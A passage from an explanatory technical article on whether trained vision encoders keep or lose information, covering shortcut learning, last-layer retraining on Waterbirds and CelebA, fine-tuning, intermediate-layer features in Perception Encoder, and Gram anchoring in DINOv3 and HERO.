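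The invariances that help can also differ between classes in a single dataset. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that, in ImageNet, altering colours does harm for flowers and rotation helps, while the reverse is true for most other classes. *Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether invariance is the whole purpose of these alterations. A designer who wanted an encoder to ignore colour could convert every picture to grey, but designers rarely do this because many tasks need colour. Training with altered colours therefore doesn't prove that the latent lacks colour, and a team that needs colour should test for it.

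### Shortcuts and ignored information

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. In one case, networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals placed in their X-rays.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues deliberately added shortcuts to pictures of handwritten digits. In one set, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit, and in another, the background texture did. Ordinary networks made no errors when these clues were present. A ResNet misread 73.8% of the digits without the pixel and 87.8% with the textures shuffled, while random guessing would misread 90%.

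Another of their experiments suggests that the encoder may have kept the digit. They built a classifier from an invertible network, whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. On ImageNet, the classifier used 1,000 of the output numbers as class scores and ignored the rest. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

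This network can't have discarded anything, because it is invertible. A separate classifier trained only on the numbers the original classifier ignored identified the classes better than the original did. The problem was therefore which numbers the original classifier used. Jacobsen and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network so that a second classifier could not find the class in the ignored numbers, which forced that information into the class scores. In the invertible network, this lowered the error on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. A similar attack on the class scores also worked on an ordinary ResNet, but the scores are the narrowest point of the network, so this result too shows only what the scores leave out.

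*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that training classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to an image made them more likely to overlook changes that altered its true class.

### Retraining only the last layer

The best evidence against blaming the encoder comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). One of its tests uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures where 95% of the birds appear against a matching background of land or water. An ordinary classifier does well on average but badly on the mismatched pictures, so the paper reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst.

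Their method has two steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the unbalanced pictures.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, discard that layer, and train a new one on a small set in which every combination is equally common.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people pictured are men, the increase was from 46.9% to 88.3%. Both scores match those of much more complicated methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets because the shortcut helps with typical pictures.

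An encoder trained only on birds against matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, so it had kept the features of the birds. This test slightly favours the network because it had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds.

A harder test used networks trained from scratch. Each image had a digit in the top half and a more complicated picture in the bottom half, and the correct label depended on the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network relied on it entirely and got every image wrong in which the two halves didn't match. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label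 only 99% of the time, a new last layer could classify the cars and trucks too. Even a few exceptions in the training data can therefore make an encoder keep a feature it would otherwise lose.

Retraining the last layer also has limits with natural images. One test uses pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. An ordinary ImageNet network classified these pictures by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the bias towards texture was therefore in the encoder, though some shape information may have been present in a form that a linear layer couldn't extract.

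These results weaken the claim that narrow training makes encoders discard nearly everything else, but they don't show that encoders are ready for unanticipated tasks. The training labels described the birds and the hair, so training favored keeping information about them. The car models in the earlier experiment were irrelevant to the labels, and a new linear layer recovered them badly. A robot also needs some labels or rewards from the new task before it can reweight the encoder's features.

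### Fine-tuning and earlier layers

When a task does poorly from the final latent, earlier layers of the encoder may still hold the information it needs. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so earlier layers hold at least as much information about the image as later ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses were very similar until about the last third of their layers. The networks may therefore have lost the detail about cars in their later layers.

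They also fine-tuned the networks by training all the layers further on each new task. Accuracy on car models then reached 91.3% for both the usual loss and cosine softmax, although accuracy with the frozen latents had differed by 23.6 points. On a collection of scenes, however, cosine softmax still scored 56.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 63.4% for the usual loss.

Performance after fine-tuning is limited evidence of what the encoder had kept, because the network can relearn missing features from the new labels. Fine-tuning can also discard features. Zhang and Bottou got poor results when they fine-tuned their joined networks together, but good results when they fine-tuned each network separately and then joined them. Fine-tuning a robot encoder for one new job may likewise make it worse for the next.

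Reading frozen earlier layers is a cleaner test, and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a Meta model with about two billion parameters that learned by matching images and videos with text. The model's intermediate layers rivalled DINOv2, which learned without captions, on spatial tasks, even though a caption such as "a dog on a sofa" doesn't give the dog's outline or its distance from the camera. They also rivalled AIMv2, which learned by writing captions, on language tasks. The most useful layer was different for each task, and it wasn't the last one.

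To make these features available at the output, Bolya and colleagues trained two more versions. They connected one to a language model and trained it to answer questions about images. They trained the other, the spatial version, to reproduce the encoder's own intermediate features at its output, with extra guidance from SAM 2, a model that outlines objects. The spatial version set a record of 66.0 on COCO, a standard test of locating objects. Some of this gain may have come from SAM 2 rather than from information already in the original encoder.

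This is strong evidence that a narrow-looking objective can produce broad features inside an encoder, so a team that tests only the output can misjudge the encoder. But language and spatial tasks needed separate versions, so even a very good encoder had no single output that suited both. A world model usually predicts one layer's latents, and its builders have to choose that layer before they know the task. Predicting several layers would avoid the choice but give the predictor more to predict.

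### Losing local detail during long training

An encoder can also become worse at some tasks while it improves at others. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied this in Meta's successor to DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without labels or captions. When they trained models with more than about 300 million parameters for a long time, the dense features of individual patches gradually deteriorated. The latent for the whole image kept improving, according to *HERO* (2026), a paper on an encoder for tissue images. A team that tracked only accuracy at naming objects would therefore have missed the deterioration.

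The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the model with an earlier copy of itself from before the damage. Let X hold the current latents of an image's patches, one per row and each scaled to length 1, and let X₀ hold the earlier copy's latents. The added loss is essentially

‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²,

where each entry of XXᵀ is the similarity between two patches. Suppose two patches show a cup and a third shows the wall. In the earlier copy, the cup patches have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the wall. If further training moves all three similarities to 0.8, the loss is 2 × (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.49) = 1.98, mostly because the cup has become hard to tell from the wall. Rotating all the latents together costs nothing, so the model can still change its code as long as it preserves these relations.

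Siméoni and colleagues used this loss to train a model with seven billion parameters, which they kept frozen for testing. It scored 66.1 on COCO, almost the same as the spatial version of Perception Encoder, although the systems built around the two encoders differ. Training on captions and training on images alone can evidently both support precise spatial tasks. But both projects needed an extra step to achieve this, as did V-JEPA 2.1 with its loss for dense features. The researchers added these steps because they already knew users would want local detail.

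*HERO* applies the same remedy to tissue images, where a pathologist may need the boundary of a small group of cells. After the main training, it trains the model for another 20,000 steps with the added loss, using a frozen copy of the model from before the deterioration as the reference.

Preserving the similarities between patches doesn't preserve everything about them. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) separates appearance, such as a patch's colour, from correspondence, the ability to match the same part of an object across two views. A variant of Gram anchoring that used an older DINO model as its reference greatly improved correspondence in a medium-sized model but had small, mixed effects on appearance. In a larger model, it made appearance easier to read from the deep layers but didn't consistently improve correspondence. A robot that has to pick out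 a red cup and then find its handle from a new angle needs both, and an encoder that scores well on one may not score well on the other.
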